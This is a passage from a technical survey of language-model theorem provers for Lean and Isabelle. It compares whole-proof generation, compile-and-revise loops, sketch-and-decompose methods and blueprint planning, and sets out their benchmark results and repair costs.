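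AlphaProof's reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. The parity script uses one tactic for the induction, one for the zero case and three for the other case. Its longest branch consists of the induction and the other case, so the script scores −4 although it has five tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose to count only the longest branch because this encourages the network to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. The network learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, but failed searches affect which problems AlphaProof tries next and how long it spends on them.

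For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is solving them. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof practises on these along with the original. Hubert and colleagues report the following results, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips and the Putnam problems are a part of PutnamBench that they kept out of training:

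| Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 points on each of the harder sets. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each one.

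An invented lemma name does little harm in a tactic search, because Lean rejects the tactic and the search tries others without using the error message. Valid but useless tactics do much more harm because Lean accepts them. If the network starts an induction on the wrong variable, the search may spend a long time on goals that don't help prove the theorem. AlphaProof's network also chooses each tactic using only the current proof state, without a written plan. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a later system that keeps the search but adds informal reasoning and a component that proposes lemmas. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems.

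### The whole script at once

*Baldur* (First, Rabe et al., 2023) eliminated the search by fine-tuning Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, to write an entire Isabelle proof from the theorem statement. The system samples up to 64 proofs, and the theorem counts as proved if Isabelle accepts any of them.

First and colleagues built the training data by joining the individual steps of existing proofs and deleting the proof states between them, which had made up most of the text. The model therefore never receives an intermediate goal, in training or in use. They argue that this matters less in Isabelle than in Coq, because the text of Isabelle's declarative proofs includes many of their claims.

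But Baldur can also write proofs without stated claims. One theorem it proved is that, for a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y), applying f to a sum over a set gives the same result as applying f to each term and adding the results. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and uses induction for the finite ones. Baldur's proof is a single command that applies an induction rule covering both cases and then simplifies.

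With 64 samples, Baldur's 8-billion-parameter model proved 40.7% of 6,336 test theorems. An earlier tactic search with a smaller model had proved 39.0% and took about six times as long on the same hardware. Baldur's rate rose to 47.5% when the model could also read the lines before the theorem in its source file, apparently in part because it adapted nearby proofs. Search was still useful. Thor, which combines tactic search with Sledgehammer, proved 57.0% alone, and Thor and Baldur together proved 65.7%.

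When a model writes a whole proof at once, a single mistake can make the proof fail, so First and colleagues trained a second model to repair failures. It takes the theorem, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and writes a new proof. For the theorem about sums, one failed attempt started an induction without first separating finite from infinite sets, and Isabelle returned the error "Unable to figure out induct rule" at line 1. To create training examples, First and colleagues ran the first model on its training theorems, kept the proofs that failed, and used the human proofs as the correct answers.

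Repair raised the success rate from 34.8% to 36.3% when both methods could write 16 proofs. The gain was small, but it clearly came from the error messages, because a repair model that didn't see them did no better than the same number of fresh attempts. First and colleagues also found that Isabelle's message describes the first error, which is usually in the first couple of lines, so the repair model had little chance to learn about later mistakes.

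### Goedel-Prover-V2

Newer whole-proof models reason at length before they write any Lean. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) allows 30,000 tokens for the reasoning and the proof. The model can work out what the goal should be after each tactic, which partly makes up for not being shown it. But Lean doesn't check the reasoning, so a mistake about a goal shows up only when the script fails. The model then receives the compiler's messages and writes a new script, at most twice.

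Lin and colleagues use Lean's results to train their model in two stages. The first is expert iteration, in which they sample many proofs, fine-tune the model on those that Lean accepts, and repeat. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model must write a new proof for half of the inputs and correct a failed one for the other half. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in this field is typically binary and depends on the completed proof, so a script whose only error is a misspelt lemma name gets the same reward as nonsense.

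This type of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Lin and colleagues use only problems that the model solves in some attempts, but no more than 75%. They also turn failed proofs into easier exercises by using the Lean tactic `extract_goal` to convert an open goal into a separate theorem. Since that goal may be false, they add both the goal and its negation to the training set.

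Long training makes the model better at solving a problem on the first try, but it also makes its attempts more alike, so 32 of them together may solve fewer problems than before. Lin and colleagues counter this by averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the model it started from.

With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 88.1% of miniF2F without corrections and 90.4% with them. On PutnamBench, corrections raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 57 out of 644. On miniF2F, generating more proofs from scratch helped about as much as corrections. An attempt with two corrections can produce three proofs, so 32 attempts can produce 96. Without corrections, the model solved 89.8% with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128. Corrections still use fewer tokens than fresh proofs, since they raise the limit for an attempt only from 30,000 to 40,000.

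Allowing a context of 128,000 tokens and up to five revisions raised the score further, to an average of 92.7% with 32 attempts. Without corrections, 8,192 attempts had solved 92.2%. The score fell considerably when Lin and colleagues withheld the error messages, as it had for Baldur.

### Writing, compiling and revising

General-purpose models can now write enough Lean to do this kind of revision without special training. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a deliberately simple harness called AxProverBase to find out which parts of such a system matter. It runs the following loop:

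1. A language model, the proposer, reads the theorem, its last attempt and some notes. It may search Mathlib and the web once, and then writes a script.
2. Lean compiles the script. If this fails, the error messages go back to the proposer.
3. If the script compiles, the harness looks for `sorry`, added axioms and tactics that only make suggestions. A second language model then checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof doesn't cheat.
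4. After a failure, the model updates its notes with what it has learned, and the loop starts again.

While writing a script, the proposer has no more access to the intermediate goals than Baldur did. Requena and colleagues give an example about rings, where ab and ba can differ. The theorem is that if ab = −ba, then (a+b)² = a² + b², and likewise for (a−b)². The proof first derives ab + ba = 0. Expanding (a+b)² then gives (aa + ab) + (ba + bb), but ab and ba don't cancel yet because they are in different brackets. The script has to apply the associative law twice, in the right places, to get aa + ((ab + ba) + bb). In its reasoning, the model tries several sequences of rewrites before finding this one, to reconstruct what Lean would have displayed.

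However, the proposer can inspect goals between drafts by putting `sorry` in the proof. The harness reports the goal at each `sorry` along with the other feedback. The model's instructions include an example, a proof that n + 0 = n that starts as an induction with `sorry` in both cases. So AxProverBase can write a sketch before a full script, but the design doesn't require it.

Requena and colleagues tested the components on 100 random PutnamBench problems, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Without feedback, all four models they tried solved only about 5% of the problems with 20 independent attempts each. Letting the model see its last attempt and the resulting errors produced the largest improvement, and adding memory produced the second largest. The model proved 7% more theorems, at a 20% lower total cost, when it kept its own notes than when it had a record of its last five attempts.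 Search tools helped least, but they were added last, so they might have helped more in a system without notes.

On the full benchmarks, with Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench and 24.0% of FATE-X. The average cost, including failures, was $12.60 per problem. It proved 59.0% of LeanCat, a set of theorems in category theory. Opus 4.5 had proved 8.25% of these with one attempt and 12.0% with four, according to the benchmark's creators. The budgets were very different, but if each extra independent attempt added so little, closing that gap would take an implausible number of them.

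### Invented names, old syntax and early errors

A syntax error near the top of a script can cause many later errors. For example, if Lean can't parse the statement of a helper lemma, later proofs that use the lemma also fail. Requena and colleagues therefore classified each failed attempt only by its first error.

With feedback but no notes or search tools, 13% of Opus 4.5's failures began with a name that didn't exist and 27% with an unsolved goal. In the full system, the figures were 7% and 36%. The number of unsolved goals hardly changed, but the number of wrong names fell by more than half. This is progress because an unsolved goal usually means that the script parsed and its names exist. The model can also use an unsolved goal to see what is left to prove, whereas an unknown name gives it no information about the mathematics.

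Google's Gemini 3 models often used features of older Lean and Mathlib versions or imported files that didn't exist, although the prompt specified the versions and the models could search the library. Bad imports, each of which wasted a round, accounted for 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models. The Claude models proved about three times as many theorems in the harness as the Gemini models, even though all four had scored about the same without feedback. Specialized provers can also go out of date, since Lean and Mathlib keep changing quickly after a model's training ends.

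### Training a model to revise

AxProverBase doesn't train its model, so Lean's feedback affects only the current problem. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to revise its scripts using that feedback. In each round, the model reads the theorem, some similar proofs that Lean has already accepted, its last script and the unedited error messages. During reinforcement learning, a script earns 0.8 if Lean accepts it, plus 0.2 if its format is also correct, and nothing if Lean rejects it. The training compares all rounds of all attempts at a theorem, so the model can learn from the difference between a failed draft and the revision that worked.

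Without the revision rounds, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on PutnamBench fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. That comparison favours revision, because the full system also wrote more scripts. Ma and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the number of attempts times the maximum number of rounds stayed fixed. With a budget of 256 scripts, 16 rounds, the most they tried, worked best on four of five benchmarks. The exception was PutnamBench, the hardest, where 32 attempts of 8 rounds solved 11.3% of the problems and 16 attempts of 16 rounds solved 10.7%. They explain that any single attempt there is unlikely to succeed, so starting more attempts helps more than revising each one for longer.

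## How do provers that write a sketch first work?

In provers that write a sketch first, one model chooses the intermediate claims and another tool or model proves them. The first such system used a hammer for these proofs, and later systems use language models.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Jiang and colleagues introduced a three-stage method in 2022. First, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, is then given three examples and turns the informal proof into an Isabelle sketch. Finally, an automatic prover tries to fill each gap in the sketch, first with eleven ordinary tactics and then with Sledgehammer. The sketch fails if the prover leaves any gap unfilled.

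One of their examples is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square. Since (a − 5/28)² can't be negative,

0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)².

Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, and the result follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states each of these lines as a claim without proving it, which leaves only routine algebra for the automatic prover. The only idea in the proof is the choice of 5/28, which the sketch provides.

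With 100 sketches per problem, the method proved 39.3% of miniF2F's test problems from human drafts and 38.9% from drafts by the largest Minerva model. The automatic prover alone proved 20.9%. It uses no language model, so the improvement doesn't show that sketches are better than full scripts.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the method with parts removed, always starting from the setting with human drafts:

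| Version | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 39.3% |
| No comments in the sketch linking its steps to the draft | 36.5% |
| No informal proof at all | 34.0% |
| Codex writes complete proofs instead of sketches | 30.3% |

The last row comes closer to comparing sketches with full scripts, since Codex wrote both. But the complete proofs got no help from Sledgehammer, so it accounts for some of the nine-point difference.

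An incorrect draft can still lead to an accepted proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to accepted proofs and found that 21 were incorrect. In 13 of these cases, the sketch made little use of the draft and the automatic prover found the proof by itself. In the other eight, Codex omitted or corrected the bad steps. Having a variety of drafts also helped. With 200 sketches per problem, the Minerva drafts led to proofs of 209 of miniF2F's 488 problems, while a single human draft for each problem led to 203.

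### Replacing the hammer

This method is limited because every gap has to be small enough for Sledgehammer to prove, and the system can't split a gap that is too large. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* fills the gaps with a language model instead. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, reasons about the problem and writes a Lean sketch whose `have` statements all end in `sorry`. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove each claim as a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as premises.

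DeepSeek used this pipeline mainly to produce training data. It picked problems that the small prover couldn't solve as a whole, but for which the prover had proved every subgoal. It joined the subgoal proofs and put DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in front of them. DeepSeek first trained the final model on a few hundred such examples, then used reinforcement learning. It also used the subgoals as training problems, which were easier than the originals and so produced more successes to learn from.

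The resulting model writes full scripts but plans them much as DeepSeek-V3 planned its sketches. During reinforcement learning, its scripts often left out lemmas from its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore penalized missing lemmas early in training, which improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. The largest version solved 88.9% of the problems in miniF2F but only 49 of 658 from PutnamBench.

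### The recursive algorithm

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, use sketches while solving the problem, and split the subgoals again if necessary. They pair a general-purpose model, the reasoner, with a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, the prover. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, developed much the same algorithm independently. In Hilbert it works like this:

1. **Direct attempt.** The prover writes four complete scripts. If Lean accepts one, the algorithm stops.
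2. **Sketch.** The reasoner searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes a detailed informal proof, and turns it into a Lean sketch. The sketch may use `sorry` for its intermediate claims, but it has to derive the theorem from them in full.
3. **Validation.** Lean compiles the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors.
4. **Extraction.** The reasoner turns each `sorry` into a separate theorem with the assumptions it needs.
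5. **Trial assembly.** The reasoner replaces each `sorry` in the sketch with a call to the new theorem. Lean compiles the whole text while the new theorems are still unproved. If this works, their proofs are all that is missing.
6. **Subgoals.** The prover makes four attempts at each new theorem. If they all fail, the reasoner judges whether the statement is true. If it judges it false, it revises the sketch. Otherwise it tries to write a short proof itself, and gives up on any failed script of more than 30 lines.
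7. **Recursion.** Each theorem that is still open goes back to step 2, down to a depth of five levels.
8. **Reassembly.** A program joins the subgoal proofs and the sketch into one file, which Lean checks.

For example, the Lean sketch of the parity theorem had two holes. Extraction turns the second into this theorem:

```lean
theorem parity_h2 (k m : ℕ) (hm : k * (k + 1) = 2 * m) :
    k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = 2 * (m + k + 1) := by
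  sorry
```

The line `exact parity_h2 k m hm` then replaces the `sorry` in the sketch.

A competition problem shows why splitting helps. The task is to find the positive integer n that makes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n an integer. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover had failed in more than 8,000 attempts, but Hilbert solved it with one layer of subgoals. The first subgoal rewrites the sum as (41n + 42)/(42n), the second concludes that 42n divides 41n + 42, and the third shows that the quotient k must be 1. It can't be 0, because 41n + 42 is positive, and it can't be 2 or more, because then 84n would be at most 41n + 42, which is impossible for n ≥ 1. So 42n = 41n + 42, and n = 42. The mathematics is easy, but the Lean proof of the second subgoal alone takes dozens of lines, mostly to convert between natural numbers, integers and fractions.

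With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, Hilbert solved 99.2% of miniF2F. The prover alone solved about 75% with four attempts. On PutnamBench, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems (70.0%), but Varambally and colleagues retried problems many times and didn't record the computation. In a second run with one attempt per problem, it solved 55.9%. A successful proof took 24.4 million tokens on average, though a few very hard problems raised that average considerably. The mean number of model calls was 5,352, and the median was 817.

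The reasoner matters more than the prover. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b, the PutnamBench score fell to 13.3%, and 87% of the failures occurred because the model couldn't produce a usable sketch. With Gemini, 27% of failures happened at that stage, 28% during assembly, and 45% when the reasoner tried to prove a subgoal. Splitting problems into more levels mattered less, at least on miniF2F, where two levels were enough to score 98.4%.

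Gödel's Poetry differs mainly in its details. GPT-5 writes the sketches, and a program finds each `sorry` by walking through Lean's syntax tree and later replaces it with the finished proof. Davis reports 90.4% on miniF2F without decomposition, the score Goedel-Prover-V2 had already reached with self-correction. Davis describes the improvement from decomposition as significant but gives no figure, so this system adds little evidence that splitting works. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies the same prove-or-split loop to verified programs in Lean.

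### Blueprints

A recursive prover builds a tree whose branches are separate, so if two branches need the same lemma, the prover has to prove it twice. When a subgoal fails, the prover also tends to split that subgoal, although the mistake in the plan may be higher in the tree.

In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead plan the whole proof as a graph. They call it a blueprint, after the plans that mathematicians write for large formalization projects. It is a single Lean file of definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem. In place of a proof, each lemma has a line such as `sorry_using [lemma_a, lemma_b]`, which lists the earlier results that its proof may use. A program checks that the dependencies contain no cycles, that the theorem depends directly or indirectly on every item, and that the model hasn't altered the theorem's statement.

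A language model then works on all the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean's compiler and a Mathlib search tool. For each lemma, it receives only the statement and the listed dependencies. If it fails to prove a lemma, it has to report either that the statement is wrong or that the proof is too hard. In a further call, the model reads all the reports and revises the blueprint. A lemma keeps its proof if neither the lemma nor its dependencies change.

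One blueprint for a 1985 Putnam problem contained the lemma that a polynomial x⁵ + … with five distinct integer roots must have at least three nonzero coefficients. The model ran out of budget on low-level rewriting and reported that the proof was too hard, but it also proposed how to split the lemma. If there is only one nonzero coefficient, the polynomial is x⁵, whose only root is 0. Otherwise it is x⁵ + axᵏ, which leaves three cases:

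- If k is 2 or more, x² divides the polynomial, so 0 is a repeated root.
- If k = 0, the polynomial is x⁵ + a, which has at most one integer root.
- If k = 1, it is x(x⁴ + a), which has at most three.

The next version of the blueprint contained a lemma for each case, and the model proved all of them.

Goedel-Architect runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model with open weights. With one initial blueprint per problem and up to 16 revisions, it solved 508 of PutnamBench's 672 problems (75.6%) for $294 in total. It solved only 200 of these with the first version of the blueprint, so most needed revision. When Chung and colleagues added informal proofs as a guide and allowed four runs, the score rose to 88.8%, at an additional cost of $986.

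One run of Hilbert on PutnamBench costs an estimated $163,000. Much of the cost difference is due to the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Hilbert's algorithm was also run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles. It solved 83.6% of miniF2F, while Goedel-Architect solved 99.2% with the same model. This result favours blueprints over recursion, but Hilbert's prompts and limits were designed for other models, and even a simple compile-and-revise loop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better than Hilbert in this test.

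### LEAP and Turing Agent

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursive search but stores it in a graph with two kinds of node. A goal is an OR node because any one proof or sketch is enough to settle it. A sketch is an AND node because it works only if all of its lemmas hold. Sketches can share a lemma, so LEAP proves it once. It can also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but later ones might.

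LEAP uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for everything, with no specialized prover. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition within two runs. Hilbert solved four of them when Kung and colleagues ran it with the newer Gemini model as its reasoner and up to seven days per run.

LEAP's developers tested the value of sharing lemmas on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 olympiad-style problems. LEAP solved 25 of the 30 easier problems and 17 of the 30 harder ones. A version that kept the search as a tree, without shared lemmas, solved 22 and 12. Hilbert solved 11 and 2, so sharing explains only part of LEAP's lead over it.

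*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem and an existing informal proof, and is aimed at research papers. An agent may split a goal only after it has proved in Lean that the child statements together imply the parent. Several agents then work on the child statements in parallel. Hilbert, Gödel's Poetry and LEAP have an equivalent safeguard, since their sketches must compile with `sorry` only in the subgoals.

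Goedel-Architect doesn't check in advance that the lemmas imply the theorem. In a blueprint, the main theorem and every lemma end in `sorry_using`, so Lean checks only that the statements are well formed. The next stage must prove the implication as well as the lemmas. The model can therefore plan more freely, but it may prove a whole set of lemmas that turn out to be insufficient.

Turing Agent proved 82.7% of 248 theorems from two Lean projects, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one submission per theorem. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, proved 86.7% with the same model. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent was ahead by 2.4 percentage points. Its machinery therefore brought no clear gain on these theorems. But it completed Lean proofs of three theorems from OpenAI's October 2026 collection that OpenAI had left partly unverified. The hardest of the three needed 108 auxiliary results.

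### False subgoals

Lean accepts a sketch even if its claims are false, and models often propose false claims. In Goedel-Architect's PutnamBench run, the model disproved at least one proposed lemma in 292 of the 672 problems.

Some of these are mathematical mistakes. One Putnam problem is to prove that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. The blueprint included the false claim that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function nᵏ. The function that is always 0 is a counterexample. The next version added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules out this function.

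Other false claims come from conventions in Lean. Another blueprint claimed that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. That is true of numbers as people usually write them, but Mathlib lists the lowest digit first, so the zero belongs at the front. Subtraction of natural numbers is also a common source of errors, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Hilbert prompts its reasoner to avoid subtracting or dividing natural numbers unless the theorem requires it.

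Hilbert uses the reasoner to check whether a subgoal is true only after the prover has failed to prove it. This saves money because the prover is cheaper, and a successful proof makes the check unnecessary. If the reasoner finds one false subgoal, Hilbert cancels the checks on the others, because the revised sketch may not need them. The reasoner's verdict is not a proof, so a mistake can make Hilbert reject a good sketch or waste the rest of its budget on a false subgoal.

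Goedel-Architect tests lemmas more reliably by letting the model try to prove their negations. If Lean accepts such a proof, the lemma is certainly false. The counterexample also helps with the repair, as the zero function did. But the model has to find a counterexample first. When it only suspects that a lemma is false, it reports that as its diagnosis, and the revision step has to rely on the model's judgement.

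### Lost hypotheses

A true claim can become false when a program or model extracts it from the sketch. For example, without the hypothesis `hm`, the extracted theorem `parity_h2` would have to hold for all k and m, but k = 0 and m = 1 give 2 = 4.

Trial assembly doesn't catch this mistake, because a theorem with fewer hypotheses is easier to use and the sketch still compiles. The problem appears only when nobody can prove the subgoal. If extraction instead adds an assumption that isn't available at that point in the sketch, the call to the theorem fails during trial assembly.

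Hilbert can make this error because it uses a language model to extract the theorems. Varambally and colleagues found this more reliable than parsing the source text or reading the goals from Lean's internal data, and it lets the model leave out irrelevant premises. Hilbert counts the `have` statements to make sure that none is missing, and Lean checks the syntax of each extracted theorem. Neither check detects a missing premise, so Hilbert relies on the reasoner to catch it when checking whether the theorem is true. Varambally and colleagues list missing premises among the faults the reasoner commonly finds.

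The alternative is to extract subgoals mechanically. *AXLE* (2026) describes a set of Lean tools that split a sketch into pieces that each compile on their own. In one example, a sketch about the greatest common divisor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 has two claims, and the tool keeps the first as a hypothesis of the second. The second claim is simple arithmetic and doesn't need that hypothesis, but including an unnecessary hypothesis does much less harm than leaving out a necessary one.

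### Subgoals as hard as the theorem

A sketch can also be valid but useless. Davis prints GPT-5's sketch of the proof that there are infinitely many primes, which has five subgoals. The first two both state that the product of all primes up to n exists, which is trivial. The third and fourth contain Euclid's argument, with this product in place of n!. The fifth states that for every n there is a prime greater than n, which is the theorem itself, and the sketch ends by citing this subgoal.

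Lean accepts the sketch whether or not the extraction keeps the earlier claims as premises of the fifth subgoal. The subgoal is easy to prove with those premises, but about as hard as the original theorem without them.

Kung and colleagues found a less obvious example while working on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam. The goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. The model unfolded the definitions to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back into a subgoal identical to the original goal. The subgoal had a new name, so the system treated it as progress and repeated the same split until the budget ran out.

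LEAP normally prevents this by having a language model review each sketch after Lean accepts it. The reviewer judges whether the subgoals are relevant, easier than the parent goal, and likely to lead to a proof. LEAP solved A5 within two runs with the reviewer, but failed in all eight runs without it. A5 is only one problem, chosen because it was hard, but the failed runs do show the mechanism at work.

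*Maestro* (2026) reviews each proposed split before writing it in Lean. One model proposes the split in mathematical language, and a second reviews it. If it passes, a third translates it into Lean declarations. The first model can also report that a split wouldn't help at this point. Without this option, it would return a split even if the split were bad.

Turing Agent reviews some subgoals for a different fault, which is that an agent may have misread a definition or assumption in the informal proof it is supposed to follow. A proof of the resulting subgoal would be correct but might not help prove the theorem. Reviewing every subgoal would take too much work, so an agent requests a review only when a subgoal introduces a new concept, has unclear assumptions, or may change the scope of the argument. A mistake here wastes time but can't change the final result, because the main theorem stays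 fixed and Lean has already checked that the subgoals imply their parent goal.

### Endless splitting

If each split produces another hard subgoal, a recursive prover can go on indefinitely. The simplest remedy is to limit the depth, as Hilbert does at five levels. When a branch fails, Hilbert can start again with a new sketch, up to four times for each theorem.

Gödel's Poetry allows 20 levels of subgoals. After that, it backtracks to the failed subgoal's grandparent, or to a goal higher up, and prompts for a different kind of proof. Skipping the parent makes sense because a long chain of hard subgoals often means that an early choice was wrong.

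LEAP and Goedel-Architect also reject any plan in which a lemma depends on itself, even through several others. This guarantees that the finished proof isn't circular, but the search can still repeat itself, as it did with the renamed subgoal in A5. Goedel-Architect limits the number of revisions instead of the depth. Each revision can change any part of the plan, so the model can abandon a failing top-level approach instead of splitting its last lemma again.

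## When an attempt fails, what does it cost to repair it?

Most attempts at a hard theorem fail, so the compute needed to prove it depends largely on how much of a failed attempt the prover can reuse. The prover can discard the attempt and sample another, have the model correct the script, or prove the broken parts separately. These options can require very different amounts of compute.

### An illustrative cost model

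The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose a proof has m steps and writing each step takes one unit of work. The language model gets each step right with probability p, and its overall plan is right with probability q.

A prover that resamples whole scripts pays m units per attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the plan and all m steps are right, which has probability q·p^m. The average cost of a proof is therefore

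m / (q·p^m).

Now suppose that the prover writes a sketch for s units and then retries each hole separately. A hole takes 1/p tries on average, so all m holes cost m/p. For every good sketch there are 1/q − 1 bad ones on average, and the prover spends B units on the holes of each bad one before dropping it. The average cost is

s + m/p + (1/q − 1)(s + B).

A prover can also write a full script and correct it in place. If it rewrites only the steps that Lean rejects, it pays m/p for the steps, plus B for each bad plan. If it has to retype the whole script for every error, it needs 1 + m(1−p)/p drafts of m units each, again plus B for each bad plan. With m = 10, q = 0.8, s = 5 and B = 30, the costs are:

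| Strategy | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample whole scripts | 443 | 21 |
| Write a sketch and retry each hole | 28 | 24 |
| Correct a script, rewriting only the failed step | 22 | 18 |
| Correct a script, retyping all of it for each error | 60 | 23 |

At p = 0.7, all ten steps are right in only 2.8% of scripts. A typical failed script has about seven correct steps, and resampling throws them away. At p = 0.95, all ten are right in 60% of scripts, so there is little waste to avoid, while the sketch still uses 5 units and the bad plans another 8.75. Resampling also uses fewer units on bad plans, because every new script comes with a new plan. A bad plan uses 10 units instead of 35.

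The first two strategies require the same amount of work at p ≈ 0.935. The sketch is better for longer proofs. With 20 steps and p = 0.95, resampling takes 70 units and the sketch takes 35.

A prover can write full scripts without the number of attempts growing exponentially with proof length, as long as it corrects each script in place and keeps the steps that worked. As with a sketch, each step has to succeed once, but the steps don't all have to succeed in the same attempt.

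The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they fail independently, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. Real proofs violate all three assumptions. A single step with a 1% chance of success takes 100 units on average, however easy the others are. If a language model misinterprets a definition, it may get five steps wrong together, which makes resampling less wasteful than the formula implies. The calculation also leaves out the work of checking and rereading, and assumes that no correction breaks a step that already worked. It explains why the strategies rank as they do, but it can't predict how much computation a real repair will take.

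### Editing or retyping

Existing systems use both whole-proof and local correction. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the model its failed script with Lean's errors and tells it to start with early errors that could cause later ones and to keep the coherent parts. The model still has to return the whole proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which models write certificates for SMT solvers and Lean to check, has an option that freezes the proof and requests a patch to a single line.

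*BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) measured how much the format of a correction matters. The test set contains 142 failed blueprints like those of Goedel-Architect. Khrulev made 91 of these by introducing one defect into a correct blueprint, such as a false lemma or a missing hypothesis. Another 39 had a sound plan but contained a lemma that simple automation couldn't prove or, in a few cases, a lemma in an awkward form. The remaining 12 had several linked defects.

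The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repaired each blueprint in three ways: by choosing from ten typed operations, such as splitting a lemma or adding a hypothesis; by writing search-and-replace patches; and by rewriting the entire file. The first way works much as ProofSketcher's model does when it edits a single node.

| | Typed operations | Patches | Full rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprints repaired, of 142 | 104 | 109 | 104 |
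| Repaired within 10,000 output tokens each | 103 | 90 | 87 |
| Relative cost per repaired blueprint | 1 | 1.30 | 2.06 |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance. The format therefore had little effect on what the model could repair, but it changed the price considerably. With a second model, Qwen3.6-Flash, patches cost 2.32 times as much as typed operations, and full rewrites cost 3.17 times as much.

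These blueprints had at most eight lemmas, and most of their defects were artificial, so the ratios may differ for large projects. Each model also had only one run per blueprint and format.

Easy editing helps less when the model still has to find a proof. Of the 24 blueprints that DeepSeek-V4-Flash couldn't repair in any format, 15 contained a true lemma that was too hard for the automation to prove directly. Splitting such a lemma sometimes worked. For example, to prove that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n, the model split the theorem into a base case, where the value is 24, and an induction step. It needed five calls in total because its first proofs of the induction step failed.

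### Turning a failed script into a sketch

A prover can also combine the two approaches by writing a full script first and, if that fails, turning it into a sketch. Liu and colleagues developed ProofAug to do this after finding that models often choose the wrong level of detail when they write a sketch directly.

One example is the theorem that a² leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The sketch states that a leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2, and that a² has the same remainder as the square of that remainder. A person would finish by checking the three cases, but Sledgehammer fails to find a proof, so this sketch is too coarse.

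In another example, the sketch is too detailed. Isabelle's `eval` command immediately proves that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12 by computing it. The sketch instead follows a textbook argument about common divisors, and it fails because the model left out type annotations.

ProofAug works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete Isabelle proof.
2. A program runs the proof and puts `sorry` wherever a command fails to prove a claim. If the error is of another kind, such as a badly formed claim, it replaces the smallest proof block around the error. The result is the most detailed version of the proof that Isabelle accepts with holes.
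3. Standard tactics and Sledgehammer try to fill each hole.
4. If they can't fill a hole, the program replaces the whole surrounding block with one larger hole and tries again.

In the extreme case, the entire theorem becomes a single hole. That would solve the second example, since `eval` is one of the standard tactics.

Liu and colleagues compared ProofAug with sketches in the style of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, using the same 7-billion-parameter model for both. With one attempt per problem, ProofAug solved 36.5% of miniF2F's test problems and the sketches solved 28.7%. The scores were 44.7% and 40.6% with 10 attempts, and 52.5% and 49.2% with 100. The lead shrinks with more attempts because the additional sketches solve some of the same problems.

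These repairs need no extra calls to the language model, but they take processor time, since Sledgehammer can run for two minutes on each hole. The improvement comes from adjusting the level of detail. When Liu and colleagues ran automation only on the gaps in the model's output, without this adjustment, prompts for full proofs did much worse than prompts for sketches.

An optional module prompts the model for a new proof of a hole before the program enlarges the hole. With a limit of 500 model calls per problem, this raised the score from 54.5% to 56.1%. Liu and colleagues also built a Lean version, which uses Lean's own tactics in place of Sledgehammer. This version raised the one-attempt score of a 1.5-billion-parameter prover from 44.3% to 50.4%.

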